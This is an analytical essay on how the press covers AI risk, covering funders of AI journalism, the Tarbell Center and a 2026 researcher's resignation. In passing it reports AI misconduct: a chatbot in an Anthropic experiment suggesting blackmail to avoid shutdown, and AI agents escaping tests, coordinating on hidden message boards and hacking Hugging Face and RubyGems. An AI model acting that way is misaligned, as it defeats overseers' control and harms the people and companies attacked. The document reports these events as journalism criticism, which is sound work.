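No outlet appears to have corrected the two-camp explanation. Newsrooms usually correct errors of fact, and articles that called the board's reasons unclear contained no obvious one. Platformer added a correction on November 21, but it was about whether OpenAI had raised $1 billion in its early years. Columbia Journalism Review, which covers the press, repeated the explanation on November 30 and named Yann LeCun, who had no part in the dispute, as the leader of the school whose members are often called "accelerationists".

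Fortune came closest to reflecting on the earlier coverage after Toner's podcast interview. It wrote that the original lack of reasons had made Altman look like the victim of "a bunch of clumsy amateurs", and that people now knew much more. The article reconsidered the directors' competence but didn't revisit the theory about accelerationists and doomers that Fortune had published on the second day.

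## Companies, campaigners and grant-makers that supply sources

News coverage of the OpenAI dispute included investors who posted their opinions on X but not the directors who said nothing. Reporters on a deadline use what is available, so anyone who wants to influence coverage of AI has a reason to make sources and stories easy to get. Companies, campaign groups and charitable donors all pay to do this, and the help they give reporters is called an information subsidy.

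### Access and money from AI companies

An AI company's press office mainly offers access. It can arrange an hour with the chief executive, or show a report to one newsroom a day early as an exclusive. The company pays for this work and chooses who benefits. Readers can usually see that a quote comes from an executive, but not what the reporter agreed to in return. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* rules out some possible terms, which suggests that some journalists accept them. The AI policy newsletter doesn't let sources approve on-the-record quotes, doesn't send them drafts, and never describes a public-relations employee as "a source familiar".

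Companies also give money to news organisations. OpenAI agreed in 2023 to give $5 million in cash to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI, the media, and the lessons of the past* (2023). In September 2026 it promised another $10 million to a fellowship programme at the Lenfest Institute, half of it in credits for its own products, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*. The Lenfest fellows are engineers, and OpenAI's *Supporting journalism from classrooms to newsrooms* describes them building tools that search a newspaper's archive or help it sell subscriptions. A newsroom may find it awkward to investigate a company whose credits it relies on, though the funding doesn't get anyone quoted in a story.

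The Pulitzer Center, which itself makes grants to journalists, complained that Big Tech was "capturing media through grantmaking" and promoting stories about extinction. It made the complaint in its announcement of its latest fellows, *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*.

### The "doom trolling" charge

In *Dear AI Companies*, a summary of his New York Times op-ed, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls AI companies' frightening publicity "doom trolling". He was reacting to an Anthropic report about AI coding agents that might improve themselves until people could no longer control them. He asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist.

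Newport argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they should stop work immediately and use everything they have to stop their rivals too, and that otherwise they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" to enrich a few shareholders. He wants them to behave like ordinary consumer companies, which explain what a product is good for and promise not to do catastrophic harm with it.

The Ford comparison already includes a mocking version of the labs' usual reply. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety among the leaders. People who accept this argument can believe the warnings and keep building without being cynical. Their belief is convenient and may be wrong, but Newport's two options don't account for it. Anthropic has also said that good governance requires more scrutiny of all AI companies, itself included,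 according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

The comparison has another weakness. If the trucks really might catch fire, drivers would want Ford to tell them, and the scandal would be that Ford kept selling the trucks. Newport's objection to the warnings themselves therefore holds only if the warnings are false. He assures readers, as a computer scientist, that companies can build useful products on generative AI without moving towards existential harm, but Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who are also computer scientists, disagree with each other about that.

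One of Newport's readers compared the labs to fossil fuel companies in the 1970s, which knew about a grave danger and carried on for profit. Another replied that those companies had hidden the harm, while AI companies advertise it. Even so, the comparison suggests that private documents are one way to test sincerity. Oil companies' internal research contradicted their public reassurances, and private messages would similarly expose an AI executive who gives solemn warnings on stage and jokes about them in private. Elon Musk's lawsuit has already made some of OpenAI's internal disputes public.

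A reporter without such documents can consider how much a company stands to lose by its warning. It risks little by saying that AI might be catastrophic, and the claim makes its product sound powerful. It risks much more by delaying a profitable model or supporting a law that would let an outside auditor block the model's release. The reporter can also look at which dangers the company publishes. Marketing would favour dangers that flatter the product, so a company is more believable if it also publishes embarrassing ones, such as a safeguard that is easy to get around. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 is a less useful test, because lawyers encourage companies to list every conceivable risk for investors.

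Even good evidence that a company is sincere wouldn't show that its warning is correct, because it could honestly believe in a danger that isn't real. The danger could also be real even if the company is exploiting it cynically, so the reporter still has to ask for the evidence behind the warning.

### Training speakers and paying video makers

The Washington Post report is mostly about campaigners. It opens in Berkeley at the end of the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for people who already make online videos. The dozen or so fellows included former climate activists and someone from BookTok, the part of TikTok about books. During the programme, they had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, such as job losses or catastrophe.

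Jeffrey Ladish, one of the speakers in *The AI Doc*, warned the fellows that nobody outside the field would understand words like "mesa-optimizers". He left Anthropic in 2022 and later started Palisade Research, which studies how AI can evade human control, but he came to think that the field had plenty of findings and too few people to explain them. He tells strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die," and they usually want to hear more. The Post's reporter still presented him as something of a character, gliding to the stage on inline skates in a muscle tank, with a "mane of golden hair".

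Some groups pay people who already have an audience. ControlAI, a British non-profit, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One video it paid for on another channel got 1.6 million, and an episode of Hank Green's *SciShow* that it sponsored got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit that warns about AI, funded 30 media projects in about a year, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month.

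These payments seem to buy attention to a subject more reliably than a particular opinion about it. Green told the Post that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", although he took the other views seriously. American rules require video makers to tell viewers when someone has paid for an endorsement. But a newspaper reporter who interviews a video maker a year later may not know about the payment or think it worth mentioning.

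Campaigners also get material from the companies they want governments to regulate. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. After this change, which Galtung and Ruge would have called accentuation, the video reached 10 million views.

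### Industry money for the opposite message

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump back super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts. These committees call AI safety groups "doomers" and accuse them of slowing American progress and promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. One committee, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

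At $100,000 a month, the Future of Life Institute's video programme would need more than eighty years to match the super PAC's total. The comparison is a little unfair, because a super PAC spends heavily on elections and because rich donors to AI safety have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade trying to persuade universities, governments and other elite institutions. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, which works on fairness and accountability, told the Post that money on both sides had polarised the field and distracted policymakers from civil rights.

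Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, received an interview request from a "Michael Chen" at a site called The Wire by Acutus. The email contained loaded questions about a Tennessee AI bill and offered only a written interview. Calvin passed it to Tyler Johnston, who reported in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen did not exist and that what he called OpenAI's super PAC appeared to be funding the site. According to Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*, the site had published nearly 100 articles, with real quotes gathered by the fake writers.

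Johnston runs an AI safety non-profit, so he has an interest in the story. He also relied partly on AI-detection software, which makes mistakes, and he says only that the funding link "appears" to exist. If he is right, though, industry critics gave real quotes to a site that was attacking them.

### The Tarbell Center's grants and donors

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit started in 2022, funds reporters and reporting. The table draws on the center's *Fellowship*, CASW's notice for science writers *Tarbell Grants for AI Journalism*, and Abu-Fadel's *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (2026).

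| Programme | Who receives the money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | Reporters who train for three months and then work in a newsroom for nine | Salaries of $75,000 to $135,000 |
| Reporting grants | Freelance or staff journalists, for stories in established outlets | $1,000 to $20,000 |
| Institutional grants, new in October 2026 | Newsrooms, reporting teams and shows | Mostly $50,000 to $500,000 |

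Roush (2026) reported in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* that the first institutional grants were $250,000 for a reporting team at NPR, the American public radio network, and $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a show that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton make in partnership with NPR. The fund's priorities include investigations of AI companies and lobbying, but also AI's potential benefits and developments in China.

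Tarbell has received almost $26 million since 2022, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) supplied 89% of the money, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, supplied 8%. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Coefficient Giving, were early investors in Anthropic, a company that Tarbell's reporters cover.

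Tarbell describes two firewalls, one between its donors and its work and another between itself and the newsrooms. It publishes the names of donors who give more than $10,000, and it asks newsrooms to disclose its support. Fellows take their assignments from the newsroom's editors, who also interview candidates before Tarbell makes its final selection.

*Transformer*, which Tarbell publishes, states in its policy that it believes there is a "non-negligible chance" that society is close to developing AI that will radically reshape it, and that such AI could pose risks to society as a whole. It covers AI "through that lens", though it promises to publish a range of opinions. A fellow at Bloomberg or TIME does not have to share these beliefs.

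### Attacks on Tarbell, and the replies

In autumn 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, revealed that OpenAI had then complained privately to NBC that Tarbell had paid the reporter and that one of Tarbell's donors was the Future of Life Institute, which the story mentioned. NBC quietly added a disclosure.

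OpenAI was right that readers should have been told this from the start. But the institute's $150,000 is only about 0.6% of the money Manifund lists. The complaint Tani describes was about who had paid for the story, not its accuracy. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, said OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting "instead of addressing the factual findings".

Later attacks went much further. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* calls Tarbell part of an "AI Fear Factory" and puts its average payment at more than $7,600 an article, a figure it attributes to Tarbell's public accounts without showing a calculation. The number is plausible for grants of $1,000 to $20,000. Tarbell had committed about $400,000 before the new fund, according to Abu-Fadel, which would have paid for about 53 articles at that rate. However, Roush (2026) noted in *Tarbell Center accepting AI fellowship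 applications* that the grants can cover any reporting cost, including a journalist's time, and $7,600 isn't a lavish fee for a six-week investigation.

The article's better argument is about selection: Tarbell doesn't need to change a reporter's copy if it can choose which reporters and proposals to fund. The education blogger Stephen Downes made the same point about the fellowships. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* quotes Tarbell's answer that it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". That is a promise about motives, which outsiders can't easily check. A grant-maker could also keep that promise and still end up with more stories about dangerous models than about AI in accounting, because of the subjects it lists as priorities.

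The panel that judges reporting grants could also be more independent. Its members include Newton and Shakeel Hashim, who edits *Transformer*, according to Creative Writing News. Newton's $480,000 came from a different fund, so his place on the panel doesn't mean he judged his own application. Roose said Tarbell hadn't interfered when Newton worked with it before.

In November 2026 the website ZeroHedge made an allegation about Jasmine Sun, a new opinion writer at the New York Times. 凤凰网's *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职* (2026), a Chinese news report, relayed it. Sun had received $50,000 through a residency at Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that also owned Anthropic shares worth more than $55 million on their first day of trading. On the day Anthropic set its share price, the Times published Sun's article about the beliefs of the company's employees without mentioning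 the connection. Omidyar Network said its residents have full editorial autonomy, and 凤凰网 noted there was no direct evidence of interference. Tarbell had also supported Sun, but Crosson said its money went to an earlier article about data centres, which disclosed the grant.

The Times could easily have added a sentence disclosing a past payment from an investor, so that readers could decide for themselves whether it mattered.

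Newsrooms that host Tarbell fellows have defended the arrangement, mostly through unnamed sources. People familiar with it at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media told Tani that fellows work under the newsroom's own editors. An unnamed media executive thought OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy". Tani found that fellows had produced real scoops, some critical of Anthropic, but still advised editors to think twice about reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. His own employer, Semafor, had ended an agreement with a fellow after several weeks without publishing any of their work. A media ethics expert he asked for an opinion declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

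### Whether grants change who gets quoted

The attacks on Tarbell show who paid, but not that the money changed anyone's choice of sources. Neither Dossier nor Tani compares the people quoted in fellows' articles with those quoted in other articles.

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, a group that tests whether AI models deceive people. Several journalists in the Tarbell programme had contacted him for articles. In a review that Manifund reproduces, he wrote that they had read the paper, asked critical questions about its limitations and made fewer factual errors than most reporters he had dealt with. A reporter with five hours and an old contact list is likely to miss working researchers like him. But this is one person's account, written to recommend a $10,000 donation to Tarbell, and nobody knows whether the same journalists would have called him without the programme.

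A proper test would compare the sources in fellows' articles with those in articles by colleagues on the same beat at the same newspaper. Applicants who narrowly missed a fellowship would be an even better comparison, since they presumably had a similar interest in AI when they applied. If the fellows quoted more safety researchers, critics and Tarbell could disagree about whether that was bias or better reporting. Someone would then have to check whether those researchers were the right people to ask about each story, and whether the fellows had also called anyone who disagreed with the researchers.

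## Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, and his post got more than 100 million views within days. ControlAI's sponsored videos had drawn far fewer views, though a view of a post may be only a glance while scrolling. Coxon had been little known, but within about two days he was on CNN. Commentators soon cast him as an "AI doomer", though he fit that character poorly.

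### The first days

Coxon had spent about three years in AI research, mostly at OpenAI, where he worked on the model GPT-4o. He had been at Anthropic for four months. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), he belonged to the pretraining team, which handles the first stage of building a model. He helped build the models rather than study their safety.

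On Tuesday, September 8, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI helps to build a better AI, which then builds an even better one, until people can no longer follow or control the process. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could "kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private.

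Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* noted that Coxon had given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the same night. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of this above 10% over the next ten years and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. By early Wednesday morning, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) had combined Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply into one story.

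Coxon was talking about the period to the end of the decade, about 2030, while Hubinger was talking about the ten years to 2036. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quoted both men accurately but began by reporting that three researchers had warned AI could destroy humans "this decade". A reader who combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date would think that Anthropic's head of alignment science saw more than a 10% chance of extinction by 2030, which he had not said.

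On Wednesday Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Axios also reported that he still had equity in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares answers the suspicion that he was advertising the company for money, but it shows only that he was sincere.

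PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) pointed out the same day that people inside and outside the industry had raised these concerns before. WIRED and TIME interviewed Coxon, and he appeared on CNN with Anderson Cooper. Other outlets then reused the interviews. Gonzales's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (2026) drew on the WIRED interview. Later that week, The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* credited information to Axios, WIRED, Bloomberg, CNBC, Politico, Business Insider and the Associated Press.

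Politicians reacted within about two days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who was already working on the subject, said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, promoted an existing bill on oversight of advanced models. Lichtenberg reported that a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

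The Trump administration was less receptive. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, warned against getting caught up in a "doom loop" and said Coxon had collected existing fears in one well-written tweet. Michael was not neutral, because the Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic and was moving its classified work to other companies. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wanted Anthropic to postpone its share sale until somebody had investigated the "whistleblower".

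The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Coxon would testify before the New York City Council on October 5 at the request of its speaker, who had also urged AI "whistleblowers" to come forward. The word is an odd fit for Coxon, who had told interviewers that he wasn't revealing any secrets about what the industry's leaders believe.

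### Three resignations compared

Researchers had resigned with public warnings before and got far less attention. Lichtenberg's comparison in Fortune is a rough natural test of news values. The magazine's journalists used generative AI as a research tool for it. The table adds a detail from Tech Brew (2026) about the week Mrinank Sharma resigned.

| | Jan Leike, May 2024 | Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Jacob Coxon, September 2026 |
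|---|---|---|---|
| Company | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Best-known words | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | "the world is in peril" | "kill us all by the end of the decade" |
| Views on X | 6.1 million | About 1 million in 48 hours | Over 100 million within days |
| Related news | OpenAI's chief scientist left the same month | At least three other prominent departures from AI companies that week | AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked websites |
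| Data centres in the US | Hardly a political issue | Opposition was just becoming a majority | At least 71% opposed one in their area |

Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's. It may have made a similar complaint about the company, but its best-known sentence would interest an editor much less, because it describes the company's priorities without saying why they matter. Coxon's words give a consequence, a date and a surprising admission by the people responsible. On Harcup and O'Neill's list, Coxon's post clearly has more magnitude, surprise and shareability.

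Sharma's post is a useful comparison because "the world is in peril" is as grave as anything Coxon wrote. But Sharma's resignation letter was two pages long, had footnotes, and was about "interconnected crises" beyond AI. He planned to become "invisible" and study poetry. These details would suit a profile, but Galtung and Ruge would have expected the letter's lack of one plain meaning to make it less likely to become news. Sharma also had to compete for coverage with Zoë Hitzig, who announced her resignation from OpenAI the same week in a New York Times essay about advertisements in ChatGPT.

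The three cases therefore fit the theory of news values but are weak evidence for it. Anyone can find more news values in a post after seeing that it did well. News values also describe editors' choices, while views on X depend on what users share and what the site's software shows them. And the view counts cover different lengths of time.

Coxon's posts probably reached a good deal fewer than 100 million people, because that figure counts views, and X can count several views from the same account. But The Next Web, citing WIRED, reported that the posts had reached more than 100 million "people", and Lichtenberg at one point writes of 100 million accounts.

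### Why this post spread

Coxon's own explanation was timing. In late July, OpenAI had disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and in August an independent report found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated it on hidden message boards. Anthropic and Meta had also reported break-ins by their own agents. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the events of the summer of 2026 made the public more receptive to alarm about AI, after years in which attempts to raise it had little effect.

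The July open letter counts against this explanation. In it, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, asked the American government to support tools for slowing AI development. The letter came after the first escape but caused a much smaller reaction. But the full scale of the Hugging Face attack became public only a month later, and a letter about policy tools is not very interesting to read.

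Lichtenberg puts more weight on anger over data centres, which people blame for higher electricity bills. Polls by several organisations found that public opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter. People who already resent an industry may well be more willing to believe the worst about it. But public opposition had only about doubled since the start of the year, when opinion was split three ways, while Coxon's post got about a hundred times as many views as Sharma's, so something else would have had to amplify the effect of that resentment.

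Coxon's insider status alone can't explain the difference, because Leike and Sharma were insiders too. Geoffrey Hinton was far more eminent than any of them when he left Google.

The reply from Coxon's colleague Hubinger was newer. Axios wrote that Hubinger had made the warning "vastly more explosive", and many people took his post for either a terrible public-relations mistake or deliberate fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares. By September 10 the post had 37.2 million views, about six times as many as Leike's resignation announcement. Hubinger hadn't resigned, so a warning evidently didn't need a dramatic exit to attract attention, but he was quoting Coxon's post, and each post must have brought readers to the other.

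The least flattering explanation is that people shared the post because many others already had. In what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", people find a claim more plausible each time they hear it, and by repeating it they make it seem more plausible to others. In a related process, an information cascade, people see that many others have endorsed something and reasonably give that more weight than their own judgement. Either can start by accident, for instance if one popular account shares a post at the right moment. As Lichtenberg notes, cascades can spread true warnings as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence that he is right.

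The view count doesn't show which explanation is right, because each would lead to a large number and all the conditions were present in the same week. A cascade could also have magnified the effect of any of the others. An hour-by-hour record of views would be more useful. Hubinger's number probably mattered more if views jumped just after he replied than if they were already climbing steeply. Figures for similar posts that week would also help. The following weekend, two more researchers, one at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind, announced that they were leaving for METR, an organisation that tests AI models. If timing were enough, their announcements should also have drawn very large audiences.

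### From researcher to "Doomlord"

Gizmodo called Coxon an "AI Doomlord" in its headline and described his resignation as "a loud prophecy of doom", best read by someone holding a flashlight under their chin at a campfire. It reported that he had frightened the singer Sheryl Crow and that he had a Wikipedia article within a day. But the same short article also explained that his main point was about competition between companies.

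The journalist Taylor Lorenz had accused Coxon of "doomer posting". He told TIME that the word "doomer" was "kind of insane", since chief executives had said much the same things in public, and told Axios that "the word doom is kind of silly".

His other remarks seem more measured than a prophet's. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared it would have to cut corners later if the race continued. He thought people at the company were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China. When WIRED asked about his plans, he mentioned writing independent commentary, or working for an auditor or regulator if AI stayed under control. The second plan suggests he wasn't certain of extinction by 2030.

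Gary Marcus also treated Coxon as a typical doomer, writing that he was apparently "a card-carrying member" of the doomers' party. Marcus noted that Coxon hadn't explained how AI would kill everyone, presumed that he relied on something like Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument, and criticised their book. Marcus may be right about Coxon's reasoning, but Coxon had described a commercial race that could end in a loss of control, and a person can think that possible without sharing Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

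Marcus defended Coxon on the facts of his career, though. People had spread false claims about how long he had worked at Anthropic, possibly taken from an inaccurate AI-written profile. Somebody had called him an entry-level employee, although he had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. A widely shared thread had portrayed him as a Democratic operative without real evidence. A month later, Ball's Prospect article *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* still introduced him as "a junior researcher" and suggested that he and Hubinger might be "mere foot soldiers", without mentioning that Hubinger leads a research team.

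### Reports of publicity help

Several people also suspected that professionals had organised the attention. Their claims differ widely in how well anyone has supported them.

| Claim | Where it comes from | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon arranged a Wall Street Journal story before posting | Gizmodo and Interconnects | Good |
| He told AI safety groups in advance and asked them to share the post | Lambert's suspicion, in Interconnects | None beyond the fact that this is common |
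| A public-relations firm, DEY., booked his interviews | Pirate Wires, citing unnamed sources | Possible but unconfirmed |
| DEY. booked Soares in advance for interviews at the same time | Pirate Wires, citing one unnamed source | Weak |
| He is a Democratic operative | A thread on social media | Marcus found no real evidence |

Pirate Wires, a technology and politics publication, announced its scoop on X on September 24. The next day, a user of the conservative forum Free Republic copied the announcement there under the heading *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, so the forum post relied on the same anonymous sources. Pirate Wires considered the story important partly because Coxon had insisted that he wasn't working with any outside organisation. If DEY. did book his interviews, and he knew this when he denied it, he misled people.

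The dates matter more than the firm's name. Someone whose post has 100 million views will get more interview requests than he can answer, so it is sensible to hire someone to sort them. Booking Soares beforehand would be different, because it would mean campaigners had planned around the resignation. The only evidence of an earlier booking comes from one unnamed person.

Lambert called the episode "an opportunistic media coordination", which seems about right given what is known. He noticed that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who also warns about AI, had appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day, which made everything look like a polished campaign. But he believed that Coxon was sincere, that nobody involved had expected such a large audience, and that most of the politicians were simply joining in. Campaigners already train people to speak about AI risk and pay for videos about it,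 so it would be surprising if none of them had helped, though their help wouldn't make the warning false.

### What Coxon was in a position to know

Marcus pointed out that Coxon had worked inside two leading AI companies, so he could report what people there believed. But Coxon had no special knowledge of whether AI would kill everyone, which also depends on such things as biology, war and how governments respond. Marcus complained that the media seldom separate these two kinds of knowledge.

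Coxon's report about his colleagues is well supported. Hubinger and Marks confirmed it, and Joe Benton, also at Anthropic, called it "broadly accurate". Axios had spent months talking to dozens of people in these companies and found them increasingly frightened. But four people's accounts can't establish what thousands of employees believe. Lambert accepted that a substantial group of employees holds such views but wasn't sure they were a majority, and Marcus assumed the belief was common but not universal.

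The prediction is much harder to check. Axios wrote that it would be reckless not to take the warnings seriously, given what insiders see before the public does, and a few lines later called them "impossible to validate or appraise". Early access to a model is a good reason to believe someone about what it can do, but a weaker reason to believe them about whether people could stop it.

Marcus asked how a clever machine that wanted to take over would kill every person, and said he had never seen a sophisticated answer. Lambert objected to an earlier step in the argument, the claim that AI will soon improve itself until it is better than people at everything. By his account, the insiders believe this because AI is improving fast, researchers increasingly rely on AI tools, and the tools are already better than people at some tasks. He replied that AI is very good at mathematics and programming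 but much worse at other kinds of thinking, and that people still have to decide how a company uses its computers. He expected self-improvement to bring much smaller gains than the insiders hope or fear.

One of Lambert's readers answered that the Hugging Face attack had already shown a serious loss of control, without any self-improvement. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), an article in The Nation, was based on this kind of evidence. Futrelle compared the summer's incidents to cockroaches, since someone who sees one probably has many more. He quoted Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who had investigated the attack, who felt that it was more than halfway to an AI takeover. Readers can check whether an incident happened, which they can't do with a probability. But Futrelle conceded that the agents hadn't shown superhuman intelligence, and people disagree about how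 far a hacked website is from human extinction. Yann LeCun, for one, blamed badly designed sandboxes.

Josh Marshall's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, in Talking Points Memo, took a position between Marcus and Futrelle. Marshall thought the insiders' percentages were "bullshitting and spitballing", and linked them to a venture-capital culture in which investors back ten extravagant plans in case one works. But he warned left-leaning critics against dismissing everything AI developers say, because the developers were plainly building systems that did things nobody had intended. Marcus's first post on Coxon, *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao*, had begun with a warning from Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians. Marshall mistakenly attributed it to "a leading mathematician named Matteo Wong". Wong is the Atlantic journalist who once interviewed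 Tao.

In Prospect, Ball found "remarkably" little scrutiny of where the claims came from, and thought people assumed that a technology's makers must know best. Some television coverage fits his description. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only reply, "Wow. Oh my god." But his description is too harsh for the coverage as a whole, because Marcus, Marshall and Lambert had all examined the claims in detail weeks earlier. They were writing commentary, though, and many people would have seen only the news reports. Linehan (2026) wrote in the Irish Times article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that coverage of the debate had left the public "uncomfortably short on answers".

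Lambert was most worried about how the episode would affect people with moderate views on AI risk. He thinks AI could cause disasters such as attacks on power or water systems, but considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. After September he expected more enthusiasts to dismiss every safety concern as "doomer" delusion, which would leave little room for views like his. He acknowledged that he also has a personal stake, because he supports openly available models and fears that a frightened government would restrict them.

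### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Many critics think that warnings like Coxon's do harm even if the people who give them are honest. Marcus argued that a decade of doomer talk had made the AI companies richer, because investors put in billions more each time somebody said that AI would kill everyone. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, likewise thought that apocalyptic ideas fed the hype and helped the industry raise capital. Frightening claims may well attract some investors, but neither writer can easily separate the effect of those claims from that of rising sales and better models. Coxon's warning also led Sacks to demand a delay to Anthropic's share sale, and a delay would not help the company raise money.

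Present-harms critics instead charge that fear of extinction draws public attention away from problems such as discrimination and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, reports three online experiments that tested this claim with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how concerned they were about various risks.

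The catastrophic headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more to begin with. Worrying about one danger doesn't seem to make people worry less about another.

This is good evidence against the charge if the charge is about what readers worry about. It is weaker evidence about a week like Coxon's, because participants in the experiments read only a few headlines, while people that week met the same warning on their phones, on television and from senators. The experiments also didn't measure newspaper space or parliamentary time, which are limited. An editor who sends a reporter to interview Coxon can't send the same reporter to a court case about a biased hiring program that afternoon. Testing that version of the charge would require counting stories about present harms before and after September 8.

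The summer's break-ins also make the two kinds of danger harder to separate. OpenAI's agents harmed a real company when they hacked Hugging Face, and people who fear extinction took the attack as a warning of worse to come. A reporter who investigated it would have addressed the concerns of both groups of critics.

Polls from around the time of the resignation suggest that Americans had more ordinary complaints about AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Lichtenberg cites, 64% disagreed that building data centres rapidly was a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. The survey came out before Coxon's post, so it can't measure the post's effect on public opinion. That effect would be hard to isolate even with polls from before and after, because OpenAI confirmed on the Friday of the same week that its agents had also hit RubyGems, a site that distributes code to programmers.
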